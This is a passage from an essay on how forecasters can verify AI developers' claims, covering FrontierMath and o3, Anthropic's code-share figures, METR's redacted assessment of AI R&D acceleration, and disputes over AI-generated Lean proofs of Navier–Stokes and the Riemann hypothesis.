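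A developer can also publish the work itself, as OpenAI did with its Olympiad proofs. Readers can then look for mistakes. If the work is a mathematical proof, they don't have to trust the developer, especially if a computer has checked every step. But the finished work doesn't show how the system produced it. Published examples are also poor evidence for a success rate, because the developer chooses which ones to publish. Ten correct answers don't show that a system solves a quarter of a benchmark. If the benchmark's problems are private, publishing the answers would also spoil the test.

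If only experts can judge the work, the developer can recruit some to grade it. For instance, the former medallists who graded OpenAI's proofs could catch errors that the company's own staff might miss or forgive. But the developer still decides whom to ask and what to show them, and the public may never hear about an unfavourable grade.

A claim has stronger support when outsiders test the system with the developer's help. METR (2026) did this for Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release. Anthropic gave METR ten business days of access, including to the model's visible reasoning, and METR ran a small number of tests. Tests like these can expose an inflated score or a result that depends on an unusual harness. But METR relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and a staff interview, so most of the numbers behind its evaluation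 were the developer's own. Anthropic could also edit METR's summary, though METR approved the final text.

The strongest support for a developer's claim is a test anyone can repeat, which requires a public model and public tasks. People noticed the difference between the two versions of Llama 4 Maverick because they could download one of them. Repeating a test exposes lucky runs and undisclosed settings. It doesn't rule out contamination, because outsiders usually can't inspect the training data, and public questions are the most likely to be in it. It also can't show what an unreleased version did. If the model runs only on the developer's computers, the developer can change or withdraw it before anyone finishes checking.

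### FrontierMath and o3

The best-known dispute of this kind began with FrontierMath, a benchmark of several hundred original problems by more than 60 mathematicians, which Epoch AI introduced in November 2024. Epoch AI kept nearly all of the problems private so that they wouldn't end up in training data. The leading models of the time solved under 2% of them.

On 20 December 2024, OpenAI announced that its unreleased model o3 had scored 25.2% on FrontierMath. The same day, Epoch AI updated its paper on the benchmark to thank OpenAI for its support. Earlier versions had not mentioned OpenAI, and some mathematicians had written problems for the benchmark without knowing that the company was paying for them.

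The details came out in January 2025, after a contractor for Epoch AI complained on the forum LessWrong. Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch AI's associate director, replied that the contract had barred Epoch AI from disclosing the partnership until around o3's launch, and that it should have negotiated harder to be open with its contributors. OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 problems. It had access to most of the problems and their solutions, under a verbal agreement not to train models on them.

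Nobody has shown that OpenAI broke the agreement. Epoch AI's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, thought the score was legitimate, but said that Epoch AI couldn't vouch for it until it had run its own evaluation. The objection applies even if OpenAI acted in good faith, because a company that can see the problems can tune its methods to them without training on the answers. Outsiders still had only OpenAI's announcement of o3's score, and the organisation they would have trusted to check it had a financial tie to OpenAI.

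OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, and Epoch AI tested it within days. The score was about 10%. Several explanations were available:

- OpenAI might have used a more powerful harness or allowed more computing time.
- OpenAI had apparently tested an earlier set of 180 problems, while Epoch AI used a later set of 290.
- The released model was not the one from December. ARC Prize, which had tested the December version on its own benchmark, said that the public o3 was a different model. An OpenAI employee said the company had optimised it for speed and everyday use.

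The change of problems can't explain the whole gap. A score of 25.2% on 180 problems is about 45 correct answers. If the larger set contained all of the smaller one, and the model had failed all 110 additional problems, it would still have scored about 16% (45 ÷ 290). Some of the difference must then have come from the model, its settings or luck. OpenAI's December chart also included a lower score, for a less generous setting, that was close to what Epoch AI later found, but people repeated the headline figure.

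Both scores could be accurate. If a forecasting question had asked whether any AI system would exceed 20% by the end of 2024, the answer was probably yes, but only on OpenAI's word. For a question about whether o3 as sold to customers could exceed 20%, Epoch AI's result suggested no. The December score was also a fair guide to later progress, since the best result of 2025 was 40.7%.

Epoch AI published an account of who owned the problems and who could see them, and promised to tell future contributors about funding and access from the start. It also set aside about 50 problems whose solutions OpenAI would not receive. A much higher score on the problems whose solutions OpenAI had than on the held-back ones would suggest that a model had benefited from OpenAI's access. When Epoch AI later added a harder tier, it disclosed OpenAI's funding at the launch and held back part of that set too.

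A set of 50 can catch only large effects. A model that truly solves 25% of such problems will typically be off by about six points on a sample of that size:

√(0.25 × 0.75 ÷ 50) ≈ 0.06

If a model scored 25% on the other problems and 15% on the held-back ones, the gap might therefore be due to chance. Scores of 25% and 2% would be much stronger evidence of contamination or tuning.

### "90 percent of the code"

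Epoch AI could test o3 once OpenAI released it, but outsiders can't test how a company writes its software. In March 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, spoke at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, about a world "where AI is writing 90 percent of the code" and said, "I think we'll be there in three to six months." He said AI might be writing "essentially all of the code" in twelve months.

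The six months ran out in September 2025. Journalists and forum writers called the forecast a miss, because people plainly still wrote much more than a tenth of the world's code. In October, Amodei answered that the prediction was "absolutely true now" within Anthropic and at a number of companies it worked with. Some critics thought this was worse than the miss, since he seemed to be denying an error. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher at Redwood Research, examined the narrower claim and judged that the forecast, read naturally, had failed even for Anthropic alone. A looser count, such as one that included throwaway scripts, might have reached 90%.

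A year later, Anthropic wrote in its August risk report that Claude wrote a "large majority" of the code merged into its production codebases, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). In its later filing to sell shares to the public, Anthropic stated that Claude had written over 90% of the company's code contributions in September.

| Whose code | When | What the count covers | Result |
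|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone's | September 2025 | All new code | A miss |
| Anthropic's | October 2025 | Not specified | True according to Amodei, disputed by Greenblatt |
| Anthropic's | August 2026 | Code merged into production | A "large majority", according to Anthropic |
| Anthropic's | September 2026 | Code contributions | Over 90%, according to Anthropic |

The original forecast is best graded as a miss. Amodei did not limit it to Anthropic, and an audience at a foreign-policy think tank is unlikely to have taken "the code" to mean one company's. In his defence, he was extrapolating from Anthropic's experience with its own work, where the change did happen, though about a year late according to the company's published figures.

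"Wrote" can also mean that a model finished a line an engineer had started, or that it built a whole feature from a short request. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes something closer to the second, with engineers directing and reviewing the work instead of typing it. This fits what Amodei expected in 2025, that programmers would still decide what a program should do and how to design it. So "AI writes 90% of the code" does not mean that programmers have 90% less to do.

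AI's share of code can reach 90% even if engineers type as much as before. Anthropic reported that each engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. If engineers still typed the same amount and Claude produced the rest, Claude's share would be 87.5% (7 ÷ 8). At ten times the old volume, it would be 90%. The share filing put the third-quarter figure at more than 45 times the 2024 level, which would make Claude's share about 98% on the same assumption.

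A rise from eight to 45 in one quarter is odd. The two figures have different baselines and may count different things, so part of the jump could be a change of measure. Anthropic warns that the eightfold figure is "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity, because it measures quantity rather than quality. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving a personal opinion that some colleagues reject, tried to estimate how much faster research had become. Kwa finds that if each line is as good and as concise as before 2025, researchers' effective output has more than doubled under every standard economic model. That assumption is doubtful. If Claude needs twice as many lines for the same function, eight times the code is only four times the software.

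Nobody outside Anthropic seems to have checked its 90% figure. The figure deserves more weight than a remark on stage because it appears in a securities filing, and a company that misleads investors in a filing can face lawsuits. Anyone using it to resolve a forecast would still rely on Anthropic's definition of a code contribution and its method of deciding who wrote each one.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

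In autumn 2026, METR tried to verify a much more important claim about Anthropic, that AI had started to speed up AI development. The amount of code written would not settle this, because a lab can write far more code without improving its models any faster.

According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, the equivalent of about two and a half people working full-time. They held around fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmark scores, computing, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for data analysis. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed that member's work.

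METR had sole control over its methods and conclusions, but it examined Anthropic's records and did not repeat the tests behind them. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models. A mistake in Anthropic's testing could therefore have passed into METR's results. Anthropic would have found it harder to deceive METR, because it would have had to keep many kinds of data and about fifteen interviews consistent.

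The public part of the analysis uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR dated each model, including those Anthropic never released, by when most employees could use it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the released models alone could be read as showing a single jump followed by the old rate of progress. Including the internal models makes a lasting change look more likely.

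METR then compared the growth in scores since October 2025 with the growth from March 2024 to October 2025:

| Basis of the estimate | Recent pace as a multiple of the earlier pace |
|---|---|
| Main benchmark analysis | 1.9, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8 |
| Other ways of analysing the same scores | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 |
| Overall judgement, including unpublished evidence | About 2, with 1.3 or 3 unsurprising |

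The 95% interval is too narrow because it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of models or the assumption about how task difficulty is distributed. As Brinsa explains, changing that assumption produces the range from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternative assumptions fit the data about equally well. METR gives two possible reasons why the figure is lower when all developers are included. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later growth, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than competitors' models.

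METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training did not explain the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current speed-up, and thought other causes had probably played a large part in late 2025. One researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to program and now tried many more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor, and Anthropic's staff had no consensus.

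In informal polls, employees used emoji reactions to estimate how much the best internal model sped up their own work, and the average answer was 12 times. METR treated this as very loose evidence. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) uses a rough calculation to show that this estimate doesn't necessarily conflict with the much smaller figure for progress. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and saw none of the redacted evidence.

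Models improve partly through more computing and partly through better methods. Let c be the share of earlier progress that came from computing. If computing grows at the same rate as before and overall progress doubles, progress in methods must speed up by a factor k:

c + k × (1 − c) = 2

If c is a third, k is 2.5, and if c is a half, k is 3. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty. Finding better methods takes both researchers' labour and computing for experiments. If the two matter equally and only labour increases, the rate of discovery rises with the square root of labour, so speeding up discovery by a factor of k requires speeding up labour by k², or 4 to 9 times. Cotra raises this to roughly 10 because good ideas get harder to find.

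That is close to the employees' 12, but the match isn't strong evidence, since Cotra says substantially higher or lower values are plausible and the poll barely counts as a measurement. The calculation is more useful as a warning to question writers that "AI has sped up Anthropic's work" could mean 45 times as much code, a self-reported 12-fold increase in personal productivity, or a doubling of the rate at which models improve. A question with a threshold of five would resolve differently depending on which measure it used.

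### The evidence that METR could not publish

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR disclosed in the opening note that Anthropic had removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". METR said the removed evidence included intermediate measures of progress, estimates of improvements in algorithms, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. It wrote that the public had to rely on METR's judgement "much more than would be ideal".

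Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This finding is very important to AI forecasters, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of the bottlenecks, so readers can't judge whether METR looked for the right ones.

Mowshowitz thinks METR is implying that its full case is stronger than the one it could publish. This may be right, and it would explain why the overall judgement is "about 2" when some of the public estimates are much lower. But METR also says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that researchers on both sides were very unsure how to put it together. Most, but not all, of METR's team agreed with the estimate. If people who had seen all the evidence disagreed, publishing it might not have settled the matter.

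Midway through the project, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing between safety and making models more capable, before METR had reached any conclusion. METR notes that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. Any outside check that depends on the developer's permission has this weakness, even when the developer pays the reviewer nothing.

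### A threshold based on an expectation

METR also reviewed what Anthropic had already told the public. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covered the danger that AI might automate AI research. It said that AI was making the company's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that the private version was less definite. Its central estimate was just below two, which Anthropic thought more likely too high than too low, but it added that exceeding two overall "seems plausible". METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

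The public sentence was defensible, since 1.97 is less than 2, but it was misleading for someone trying to resolve a question with a threshold of two, because it made a figure just under the threshold look well under it. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought the models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

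METR (2026) had already judged in May that the corresponding section of the February report did not adequately support its conclusion. Among other problems, the report drew on a staff survey with a small sample and coarse questions. In an updated version of the review, METR noted that the report also relied substantially on evidence Anthropic had not published.

The threshold comes from Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the precautions it will take as its models become more capable. Anthropic had revised the threshold since the February report. According to Cotra's summary, the version in force from July requires Anthropic to "observe or expect" overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research. The doubling must also be plausibly attributable to AI rather than to more computing or other inputs.

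In early November, Anthropic said in its share filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. After reading METR's assessment, Cotra thought Anthropic had already met it. On 10 November, Anthropic amended the filing to say that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models".

Under the policy, Anthropic can meet the threshold by making a forecast about itself, which is strange for a milestone. The filing alone can resolve a question on whether Anthropic would announce that it had met the threshold, with the answer yes. It can't do the same for a question on whether AI had actually doubled the company's rate of progress, because Anthropic specifically declined to say that.

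METR's estimate doesn't settle the second question either. If the pace has doubled and 80% of the increase comes from AI, then AI alone has raised the pace to about 1.8 times the old rate (1 + 0.8 × 1), just short of doubling it. METR also measured from March 2024, and a slow stretch for Anthropic before late 2025 could make the later increase look larger than it is. The multiple might be lower if measured against the policy's baseline, the fastest sustained rate before AI was much help. Cotra's reading is reasonable given a threshold that requires only a plausible link to AI, but METR's range of 1.3 to 3 is too wide to show that Anthropic had passed a multiple of two.

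### Why developers limit access

Security is one of several reasons developers don't let outsiders check everything. Each additional person with access to an unreleased model or internal systems makes a leak more likely, and a model may have dangerous abilities that the company hasn't yet learned to control. Benchmark makers face a milder version of this problem, since FrontierMath would be of little use if Epoch AI let everyone read the problems.

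Anthropic gave competition as the reason for its redactions, which it said were aimed at information that "could accelerate other AI developers". Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other laboratories how to go faster. This argument is convenient for Anthropic, which profits from keeping its methods secret, but it is still serious, because someone who worries about AI speeding up its own development shouldn't want instructions for doing it to be public.

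Critics reply that a company can share secrets with someone without publishing them. The journalist Kelsey Piper has suggested that Congress subpoena Anthropic for the full evidence. Mowshowitz supports the idea, although he would accept the redactions if the alternative were no report. A subpoena would remove the developer's control over what lawmakers see. It would help forecasters less, because they would still have to trust somebody else's reading of the documents.

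Anthropic has been giving outside evaluators more access. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed one section of Anthropic's August risk report using only the internal version, and Anthropic could veto publication of their review. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) describes broader access, announced in October, under which six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment. Anthropic can still require redactions. Irene Solaiman, policy chief of the AI company Hugging Face, responded that the evaluators' expertise and tests that others can repeat matter as well as access. That seems right. METR formed a better-informed opinion during its eleven weeks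 inside Anthropic than any outsider could have, but a second group can't repeat the work unless Anthropic invites it in.

The last reason is that developers release models every few weeks or months, and a thorough outside check can take longer than that. METR had ten business days with Mythos 5.1, enough only for what it called a preliminary assessment. Brinsa objects that delay is most dangerous when models help to build their successors, because a company may already be using a much stronger system before outsiders have assessed the last one. That is a strong objection for someone who has to decide whether a release is safe, but the resolver of a forecasting question can wait several months for better evidence, provided that the developer still allows someone to collect it.

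## When a proof is correct and the milestone is still disputed

Anyone who uses METR's assessment of Anthropic has to trust METR about the evidence Anthropic removed. A computer-checked proof requires much less trust, and in 2026 AI systems produced such proofs of some famous theorems. People mostly accepted that the proofs were correct, but they argued about whether a system had proved the theorem people had in mind, whether somebody had proved it before, how much humans had contributed and whether anyone understood the proof.

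### What a Lean check settles

To check a theorem in Lean, someone first writes it as a precise statement in code. A person or an AI system then writes the proof, and a program called the kernel accepts it only if every step follows from Lean's axioms or from something already proved. An accepted proof establishes that the theorem is true as written, but people can still dispute whether it is the theorem mathematicians meant, who found the proof, and whether the proof is new.

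Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, shows how easily a theorem can be misstated. It gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem: for natural numbers a, b, c and n, with n at least 3, aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ. This is false in Lean, where the natural numbers include 0, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. The mistake would soon be noticed, because Lean's kernel should reject any proof of a false statement. A statement that is too weak is more dangerous. If the writer had allowed only n = 3, Lean would accept a proof, but only of a special case that mathematicians settled in the eighteenth century.

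A Lean expert can spot the problem with zero at a glance, but other statements depend on thousands of lines of definitions. Axiom, an AI company, announced a computer-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of symmetry. Its statement relies on about 5,600 lines of AI-written definitions, and the Xena post's author had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked all the difficult ones. The post argues that the best evidence that the definitions are right is that Axiom's system proved the theorem. Presumably, most mistakes in the definitions would have made the theorem false.

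Checking a proof can also require a very large computer. Anthropic produced a 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem and asked the same author to examine it. The author's own machine ran out of memory, so Anthropic lent one with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. The check was still useful, but an outsider could do it only with the developer's help.

### Erdős problems that were already solved

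The mathematician Paul Erdős left behind more than a thousand problems, and a website run by the mathematician Thomas Bloom records which are still open. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, then a vice-president at OpenAI, posted that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten previously unsolved Erdős problems. Bloom called this a "dramatic misrepresentation", and Weil deleted the post. The website listed a problem as "open" if Bloom didn't know of a paper that solved it, and GPT-5 had found such papers by searching the literature.

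Finding a forgotten paper is a different ability from solving a problem that has defeated everyone, though it is useful and made Bloom's list more accurate. A forecasting question about how many problems "listed as open" an AI would solve could have wrongly resolved yes on these results. A Lean check wouldn't have prevented this, because a correct proof compiles whether it is new or copied from an old paper.

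Nobody can prove that a result is new; they can only search for an earlier one and not find it. This seriously weakens claims of novelty for obscure problems, because few people have ever looked them up. It hardly matters for the most famous problems, because any earlier solution would have been news.

### Navier–Stokes: which problem, and whose idea

The Navier–Stokes problem, one of the Millennium Problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers prizes, is, in effect, whether the equations of fluid flow can "blow up", meaning that the speed of a smoothly flowing fluid becomes infinite at some point. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had proved they can. According to The Pioneer's *OpenAI’s maths breakthrough claim has become a fight over credit and trust* (2026), about 10,000 agents working at once reached the result in 88 hours. GPT-6 Astra needed another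 17 hours to write the proof in Lean and check it.

The proof is correct, but one dispute was about whether it solves the right problem. Clay's official description, which the mathematician Charles Fefferman wrote in 2000, includes an option that allows an external force to act on the fluid, as gravity does. OpenAI's proof uses a force designed to cause a blow-up. Howlett explains in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?* that most experts think of the problem without any such force, because they want to know whether a fluid can blow up by itself. Nine days after the announcement, three mathematicians posted a proof that OpenAI's method can never work without a contrived force. "The most important problem is unsolved," the mathematician Luis Silvestre told Howlett, though he agreed that Clay's was settled.

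This resembles the spurious resolutions of forecasting questions, except that Fefferman wrote the option with a force into the problem, while nobody who wrote about deaths in the South China Sea had a fishing accident in mind. Fefferman told Quanta Magazine that he was "thrilled that the problem was solved". A question about the Millennium Problem should therefore resolve yes, but OpenAI's proof should not resolve a question about blow-up without a force.

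The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Description and Rules* (2022) allows Clay to pay a small prize instead of the million dollars for a counterexample that removes only a special case and leaves the real problem unsolved. This provision excludes Navier–Stokes and P versus NP, where an answer in either direction goes through the standard procedure.

The question about blow-up without a force may soon have an answer too. On 20 November, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician who works at Anthropic, posted a 79-page paper arguing that such blow-up can happen. AI helped them throughout. But the next day Faisal (2026) reported in *AI Helped Claim the 'Real' Navier-Stokes Proof* that they had not released the numerical calculation the proof depends on, so a resolver should wait for it.

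The other dispute was about credit, and it involved the same two mathematicians. They had worked privately for about a year on related problems, using AI models from several companies. The dates come partly from Buckmaster and partly from OpenAI:

| Date in 2026 | Event | According to |
|---|---|---|
| 15 August | Buckmaster and Alpöge obtain their key result on the Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction | Buckmaster |
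| 1 September | OpenAI starts its agents after hearing rumours that two Millennium Problems had been solved | OpenAI |
| 3 September | Buckmaster contacts an OpenAI mathematician | Buckmaster |
| 5 September | OpenAI's agents reach their result | OpenAI |
| 7 September | Buckmaster announces the Euler result | Public post |
| 8 September | OpenAI announces the Navier–Stokes result | Public announcement |

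Both sides agree that OpenAI had heard something before it started, but they disagree about what it used. Buckmaster alleged that OpenAI had learned of the pair's progress and adopted the same method. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI denied this, saying, "We did not use their prompt or models or proof." Howlett's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* reports that Bubeck also said the company's model had solved the Euler problem independently and by totally different means, though the full Navier–Stokes proof follows a method similar to the pair's.

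Buckmaster also asked whether OpenAI had trained the model on the pair's sessions in Codex, its programming tool, where they had been putting all their drafts. In the statement that Willison (2026) quotes in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, Buckmaster reports being told that the model did not look up user data, but getting no answer about training. This is the contamination problem again, with a research draft in place of a test question. Outsiders can't tell from the proof whether the model was trained on the drafts.

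Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, mathematicians in Madrid, devised the strategy of forcing a blow-up before either project began, and Quanta Magazine reports that both teams relied heavily on it. According to Scientific American, Buckmaster thinks Martínez-Zoroa deserves a Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics. So even on OpenAI's account, its agents completed a plan that people had started. It is still remarkable that a machine did this in 88 hours, and most mathematicians who had the same plan available had not managed it, but it is weaker evidence that AI can find a new line of attack.

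### The 722 manuscripts

In October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased model and withdrew three of them the next day because of a sign error. None of the three came with Lean code, which would probably have exposed the mistake. The three are about 0.4% of the total, but the actual error rate may be higher, because this figure counts only the mistakes that people had found.

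According to the Xena post, around 45% of the papers had some Lean code, but for about 38 of the 290 theorems with code, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper gives a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question in algebra that had been open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI had not claimed otherwise, and the post's author guesses that the company published while some of the Lean work was unfinished.

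Suppose a question had asked whether AI would produce at least 275 new theorems "with Lean proofs" by the end of 2026, and this was the only evidence. The answer would be yes if every result that came with code counted (290), but no if only those whose code states the main theorem counted (about 252). Checking 722 papers takes longer than posting them, and in November nobody had yet systematically checked that the rest of the code compiled and proved what it was supposed to, though the post's author saw no reason to expect failures.

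The same gap appeared again in December, when OpenAI posted six papers on four-dimensional spheres. As GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) explains, the Lean proof covers one "exotic" sphere, which has the overall shape of the standard one but a different smooth structure. One is enough to disprove the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. The papers go further and conclude that there are infinitely many, which the Lean proof doesn't cover. (Despite the name, this is not the Millennium Problem that Grigori Perelman solved.)

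### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis concerns the zeta function, a formula closely tied to the prime numbers. The function takes a complex number, which has a real and an imaginary part, and returns another. Bernhard Riemann guessed in 1859 that the function equals zero only at inputs whose real part is ½, apart from some well-understood exceptions.

In August 2026, Anthropic announced a result that was easy to mistake for progress on the Riemann hypothesis. Mathematicians had already shown that at least 41.6% of the zeros are where Riemann expected, and an unreleased version of Claude raised that lower bound to 67.2%. Howlett points out in *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* that even 100% would not have been enough. Infinitely many exceptions could remain, just as 100% of whole numbers are not perfect squares, yet there are infinitely many squares.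 James Maynard, a mathematician at Oxford, saw "no pathway" from these approaches to the hypothesis.

On 20 November, Alpöge released a proof, found with Claude, of the hypothesis. Maynard may still have been right about the August approaches, but anyone who took the remark as a forecast for AI would have been badly wrong within about three months.

There was no ordinary paper. Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, describes a four-page note accompanied by Lean source code. The code ran to about 17 million lines in 175,187 files. At one line a second for eight hours a day, reading it would take 590 days. Volunteers instead checked it by computer, and by the next day the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) had certified that it met all four of the Xena post's tests:

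| Test | How people checked it |
|---|---|
| The Lean statement is the Riemann hypothesis | The statement was already in Mathlib, Lean's main library, and experts in number theory had vetted it |
| The code compiles | Dozens of people compiled it without errors |
| The code proves that statement | Two independent tools compared the theorem with a separate copy of the Mathlib statement |
| The proof is valid | Lean's kernel and several independently written checkers accepted it |

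The last test mattered because Lean's kernel had recently had a bug that could let a false proof through. A bug in one checker is unlikely to be in all the others, and two of them have been formally proved never to accept a false proof. People also looked for hidden assumptions, because an author could "prove" the hypothesis by assuming it somewhere in the 17 million lines. Sutherland (2026) found that the main theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms (*Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*). Rubinstein (2026) got the same result from a separate check and published the scripts so that others could repeat it (*Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*). No benchmark score in the earlier sections was verified nearly this well.

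Human understanding of the proof was much further behind. With help from three AI systems, Rubinstein wrote a 265-page draft that explains the proof in the style of ordinary number theory. It derives the hypothesis from one main inequality, then reduces that inequality to thirteen further statements, none of which it proves outright. As of 22 November, a mathematician who had read the whole draft would still have had to trust the Lean code for the hardest part. This makes no difference to whether AI can help to prove theorems of this difficulty, but it matters to mathematicians, who usually want a proof to teach them something they can use elsewhere.

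It is also hard to say how much of the proof is Claude's. Alpöge said he had proposed the initial strategic vision during about six weeks of intense collaboration, according to Daily Baltic's *AI helps tackle Millennium Prize problems, but prizes remain unclaimed* (2026). That could mean a sentence suggesting a direction or the idea that made the rest possible, and the finished code can't show which. For the August result, by contrast, Anthropic reported that its staff had done little more than encourage Claude to keep going.

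### What Clay requires for the prize

Clay's rules, which date from 2018, set four conditions for a prize:

1. A qualifying outlet, normally a refereed mathematics journal of worldwide repute, has published the solution.
2. At least two years have passed since then.
3. The solution has won "general acceptance in the global mathematics community".
4. It answers the questions in the official description.

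Clay judges the last two conditions at its sole discretion. To measure acceptance, it may consider how many good papers, conferences and awards have dealt with the solution. If a solution gets that far, Clay can appoint a committee of at least three people, two of them experts in the subject, to examine it in detail. Clay's deliberations stay private for fifty years unless its governing bodies agree otherwise, and it doesn't have to explain a refusal.

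The rules do not mention human understanding. That requirement comes from the Clay Mathematics Institute's statement of 4 December, *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026). Clay calls the Riemann announcement a moment of "enormous historic significance" and accepts that Alpöge's proof has been "formally verified", but expects the path to "the required state of rigorous human understanding" to be arduous. It acknowledges that the rules were written when formal verification was far less developed, but maintains that their principles, which concern correctness and "the broad acceptance that flows from understanding", still hold.

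The wording of the rules alone would allow mathematicians to generally accept a proof because several programs had checked it, even if no one could explain it. Clay evidently reads the rules differently, and a forecaster should use Clay's reading because Clay is also the body that interprets them.

The Clay Mathematics Institute was more cautious about Navier–Stokes. Its *Navier-Stokes Announcement* (2026), published three days after OpenAI's, described the problem as "apparently" settled and the prize process as "deliberately unhurried". OpenAI has said it won't claim the money, but that matters less than it seems because Clay doesn't accept submissions. It would matter more if nobody published the proof in a journal, because the prize's two-year waiting period would never begin.

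A dispute over credit could also delay an award. Under the rules, Clay must pay special attention to whether a solution depends crucially on earlier insights, and it may include the people who had them in the prize. Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa would have a good case for being included. If Clay can't decide who deserves the credit, it may award nothing. Perelman turned down the prize for the Poincaré conjecture partly because Clay had not included Richard Hamilton, whose work Perelman considered important to the proof.

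### Three questions about the same proof

Someone writing a question about the Riemann hypothesis in early 2026 could have chosen any of three natural wordings. In early December they would resolve differently:

| Wording | Answer in early December 2026 | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| "AI proves a Millennium Problem" | Yes | Claude and Alpöge found a proof, and independent checks confirmed it |
| "Clay awards the prize for an AI proof" | No | No journal has published the proof, and the two-year wait hasn't begun |
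| "AI proves it without human help" | Probably no | Alpöge supplied the initial strategy |

A strict resolver could object to the first answer because a person took part. But OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof already satisfied that wording in September. Mathematicians coordinated the agents but, according to Daily Baltic, did not contribute as subject experts. People contributed less during that work than during the work on the Riemann hypothesis, but many experts had a different problem in mind, whereas nobody doubts that the Riemann hypothesis is the right problem.

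The second question can't resolve yes until Clay awards the prize. Even if a journal published a complete account of the Riemann proof before the end of 2026, Clay could not award it before late 2028 without changing its rules, though it has the power to change them. The rules provide for awards to people, so Clay might honour Alpöge, or mathematicians who had turned the Lean code into something readable. The resolver would then have to judge whether that was a prize "for an AI proof".

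The answer to the third question depends on what counts as "help". If choosing a promising strategy counts, the Riemann proof doesn't qualify. If using ideas from human papers counts, the Navier–Stokes proof doesn't qualify either, and neither, probably, does any other proof by a system that learned mathematics from people. Even if neither counts, whoever resolves the question would still have to decide whether telling the system to keep going is help.

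A question's wording can greatly change a forecaster's score. If a question on whether AI would solve a Millennium Problem in 2026 resolves yes, the summer forecast of 5% that Alexander reports gets a Brier score of 0.9025, close to the worst possible score of 1. The same forecast on whether Clay would award a prize for an AI proof in 2026 would almost certainly score 0.0025, which is nearly perfect. Even 5% would have been a little high for that second question, because the two-year wait in Clay's rules already ruled out an award by December.

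## Who decides, and how questions can be written to hold up

A careful writer could have told forecasters which of the three Riemann questions they were answering, but a resolver might still have had to decide whether telling a system to keep going counts as help. Rules rarely cover every case, so someone eventually has to choose between the question's wording and what its writer wanted to find out.

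### The letter of the rules or the intention behind them

The argument for applying the letter of the rules has three premises:

1. The written rules are the only thing that all the forecasters have in common, so people rely on them.
2. A resolver who departs from the rules changes the question after people have committed their forecasts or their money.
3. A resolver who may depart from the rules can favour a friend, a popular answer or their own bet, and outsiders can't tell this from honest judgement.

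On this view, the resolver should follow the rules even when the result is silly, and the writer should do better next time.

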